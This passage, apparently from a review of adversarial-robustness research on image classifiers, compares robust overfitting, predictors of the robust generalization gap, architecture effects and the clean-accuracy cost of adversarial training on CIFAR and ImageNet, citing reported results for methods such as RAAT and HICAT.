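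| | Plain adversarial training | With averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test accuracy | 83.75% → 84.82% | 82.35% → 82.79% |
| Robust, 10-step PGD | 52.64% → 44.92% | 55.79% → 54.83% |
| Robust, AutoAttack | 47.74% → 41.84% | 50.59% → 49.62% |

The late decline in accuracy under PGD shrank from 7.72 points to 0.96. Accuracy at the best epoch also rose by almost 3 points under AutoAttack, but clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, reduced the late decline only to 4.80 points. Two other methods that soften the labels reduced it to 0.50 and 1.09 points.

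This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish it. Soft labels also regularize a network in general, so they could reduce overfitting even if ambiguous images didn't cause it. The result for small budgets also fits the explanation of Schmidt and colleagues, since their task needs fewer examples as $\varepsilon^2$ gets smaller. A more specific test would compare softening only the labels of the difficult images with softening only the labels of an equal number of easy ones.

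### Predicting the robust gap

Researchers have proposed many measures meant to predict, from the training images alone, how well a network's robustness will carry over to new images. Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, tested them on 1,344 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, varying the network design, training method, batch size, augmentation and other settings. The gap between robust accuracy on the training and test images ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks had 100% robust accuracy on their training images under 10-step PGD, but none had more than 65% on the test images.

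Two measures taken on attacked training images predicted the gap best, and about equally well. The average loss had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the gap, so in about 89% of pairs the network with the lower loss had the larger gap. The average margin between class probabilities had a correlation of 0.79, so networks with larger margins also tended to have larger gaps.

These correlations are less informative than they look, because low loss on attacked training images usually means high robust training accuracy, and the gap is that accuracy minus robust test accuracy. The sample also includes networks with ordinary training, which can have a gap near zero because their accuracy under attack is low on both the training and test sets. The more useful finding is that robust test accuracy was highest when the loss on attacked training images was between 0.5 and 1.0. Below that range, lower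 loss went with lower robust test accuracy, as expected from robust overfitting.

Kim and colleagues therefore also compared networks with similar losses. Among these networks, the best predictor of the gap was the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels of the unperturbed training images. Networks with larger gradients tended to have smaller gaps, but the correlation was only −0.35. Measures of flatness, which estimate how little the loss changes when the parameters change, are popular but mostly predicted the gap poorly. All the correlations varied widely with the training settings, and none of the measures could replace an attack on held-out images.

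### Adversarially trained ResNets, DenseNets and MobileNets

Among ordinarily trained networks, clean accuracy says little about robust accuracy at 8/255, because nearly all of them fail. Adversarially trained networks differ enough to make a comparison possible. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, trained seven standard designs on CIFAR-10 with the same adversarial training procedure and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255:

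| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 76.79% | 45.50% |
| VGG-16 | 14.7 million | 77.38% | 44.38% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 78.38% | 45.10% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 79.15% | 45.35% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 9.1 million | 81.86% | 46.04% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 million | 82.72% | 47.46% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 86.43% | 46.90% |

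In 17 of the 21 pairs of networks, the one with higher clean accuracy also had higher robust accuracy. Three of the four exceptions involve MobileNetV2, which matched the two ordinary ResNets in robustness with far fewer parameters. Its 0.15-point lead over the ResNet-50 amounts to only 15 test images. Robust accuracy also spans only 3.1 points across the networks, compared with 9.6 points for clean accuracy.

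These networks had probably overfitted. Guo and colleagues trained them for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate after 100 and 150, and do not mention early stopping. Their ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 45.1%. Under a weaker attack, a ResNet-18 that Dong and colleagues trained on the same schedule had 52.6% at its best epoch and 44.9% at the end. Guo and colleagues' wide ResNet had 46.9%, which is close to the 48.6% that Rice and colleagues measured at the end of training and well below the latter's best of 56.8%. The designs might rank differently if each were stopped at its best epoch.

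Guo and colleagues also looked for what robust designs have in common. They trained one large network that contained many smaller ones, drew 1,000 of these at random and trained each for three more epochs. Networks with a larger share of the possible connections had higher robust accuracy. However, adding connections often added convolutions, and robust accuracy also rose with the number of convolutions, so extra capacity may explain part of the effect.

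The researchers used the results to design new networks, called RobNets. The smallest had a clean accuracy of 78.05%, lower than five of the seven standard designs, but a robust accuracy of 48.07%, higher than all seven. Clean accuracy is therefore a fair guide to robustness among the standard designs, but it can be misleading for designs chosen for robustness.

On ImageNet, clean and robust accuracy both rose with network depth. A ResNet-50 reached 60.2% clean accuracy and 31.8% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, while a ResNet-152 reached 64.4% and 36.0%.

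### The loss of clean accuracy

Clean and robust accuracy rise together among these networks, but all of them may have lower clean accuracy than they would with ordinary training. Bunzel estimates this loss for the adversarially trained models on RobustBench by comparing each with an ordinarily trained network. A comparison was available for 184 of the 186 models, but only 90 of the comparison networks have exactly the same design. The other 94 have a related design, such as a 40-layer wide ResNet in place of a 70-layer one.

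| Images and budget | Mean loss, all matches | Mean loss, exact matches | Clean accuracy, all models | Clean accuracy, ten most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 7.6 points | 7.9 (41 models) | 87.5% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 3.5 points | 4.0 (9 models) | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 17.5 points | 14.0 (10 models) | 66.6% | 74.9% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 8.5 points | 8.5 (30 models) | 73.1% | 77.9% |

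The loss in accuracy is smallest for the $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy is also highest. Only two robust models were more accurate than the ordinary networks they were matched with, by 0.40 and 0.39 points. The true loss may be larger than these figures, because some of the robust models had additional training data and because Bunzel's ordinary networks for ImageNet were trained with an older recipe, although better recipes exist for the same designs.

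On all four benchmarks, the ten most robust models had higher clean accuracy than the average model. Larger networks, more data and better training methods can improve both clean accuracy and robustness, so this does not show that one causes the other. MeanSparse, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% clean accuracy, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model's clean accuracy.

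### Smaller losses and smaller gaps

Recent methods have reduced the loss of clean accuracy, but only slightly when they use no additional data. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images so close to the decision boundary that a perturbation of 0.8/255 could change their predicted label. Using weaker attacks on these images during training hardly changed the network's robust accuracy, and attacks of a suitable strength raised its clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images made the network much less robust.

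Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a smaller budget for images near the boundary. It also makes the network's predictions change more smoothly between altered versions of an image. These are averages of three runs on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack:

| | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | Wide ResNet, clean | Wide ResNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
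| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |
| RAAT++ | 79.70% | 47.50% | 82.80% | 52.10% |

RAAT improved the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 0.8 points and its robust accuracy by 1.2, but the model is still about 9 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ResNet-18 in Bunzel's comparison (93.02%). RAAT++ uses a loss that puts more emphasis on robustness. For the wide ResNet, it raised robust accuracy by another 0.3 points over RAAT but lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points.

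Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, tried to narrow the robust gap. Some earlier methods, such as UIAT, also perturb each training image in the direction opposite to the attack, which makes the network more confident in the correct label. They use the result as a target for the attacked version. Luo and colleagues found that these perturbations shift the network's attention from the object to the background. Their method, HICAT, estimates whether each image's background helps or misleads the network and corrects the target accordingly, whereas its predecessor, DHAT, always removed the background's influence.

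They trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with eight methods, with and without 500,000 extra images that had no human labels. Here are the results for four of the methods, before and after adding those images. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, and the gap is measured under 10-step PGD.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 82.99% → 84.70% | 50.67% → 52.30% | 9.52 → 8.40 |
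| UIAT | 82.94% → 87.25% | 52.17% → 55.20% | 7.92 → 9.00 |
| DHAT | 83.95% → 88.45% | 53.10% → 56.45% | 3.51 → 2.25 |
| HICAT | 85.92% → 89.10% | 54.56% → 57.55% | 2.86 → 1.95 |

These gaps are far smaller than the roughly 50 points that Schmidt and colleagues found. The training schedule probably explains part of the difference. Luo and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and first cut the learning rate after 80, which left 20 epochs for robust overfitting to develop, compared with 100 in Rice and colleagues' experiments. But all eight methods used the same schedule, so it does not explain why HICAT's gap was smaller than the others'.

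The additional images raised clean accuracy by 1.5 to 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 1.6 to 3.4 points across all eight methods. This supports the view that the usual training sets are too small for robust learning, and shows that more data can recover some of the lost clean accuracy without reducing robustness. The robust gap narrowed for six methods and widened for two.

The gap can also widen when the additional images are generated. With 50,000 generated images added to CIFAR-100, UIAT's robust accuracy rose from 29.03% to 30.98%, but its gap grew from 11.70 to 14.32 points. HICAT's robust accuracy rose from 31.24% to 36.20%, and its gap shrank from 3.12 to 2.51 points. UIAT became more robust on unseen images even though its gap widened, so a change in the gap alone does not show whether a training method has improved.
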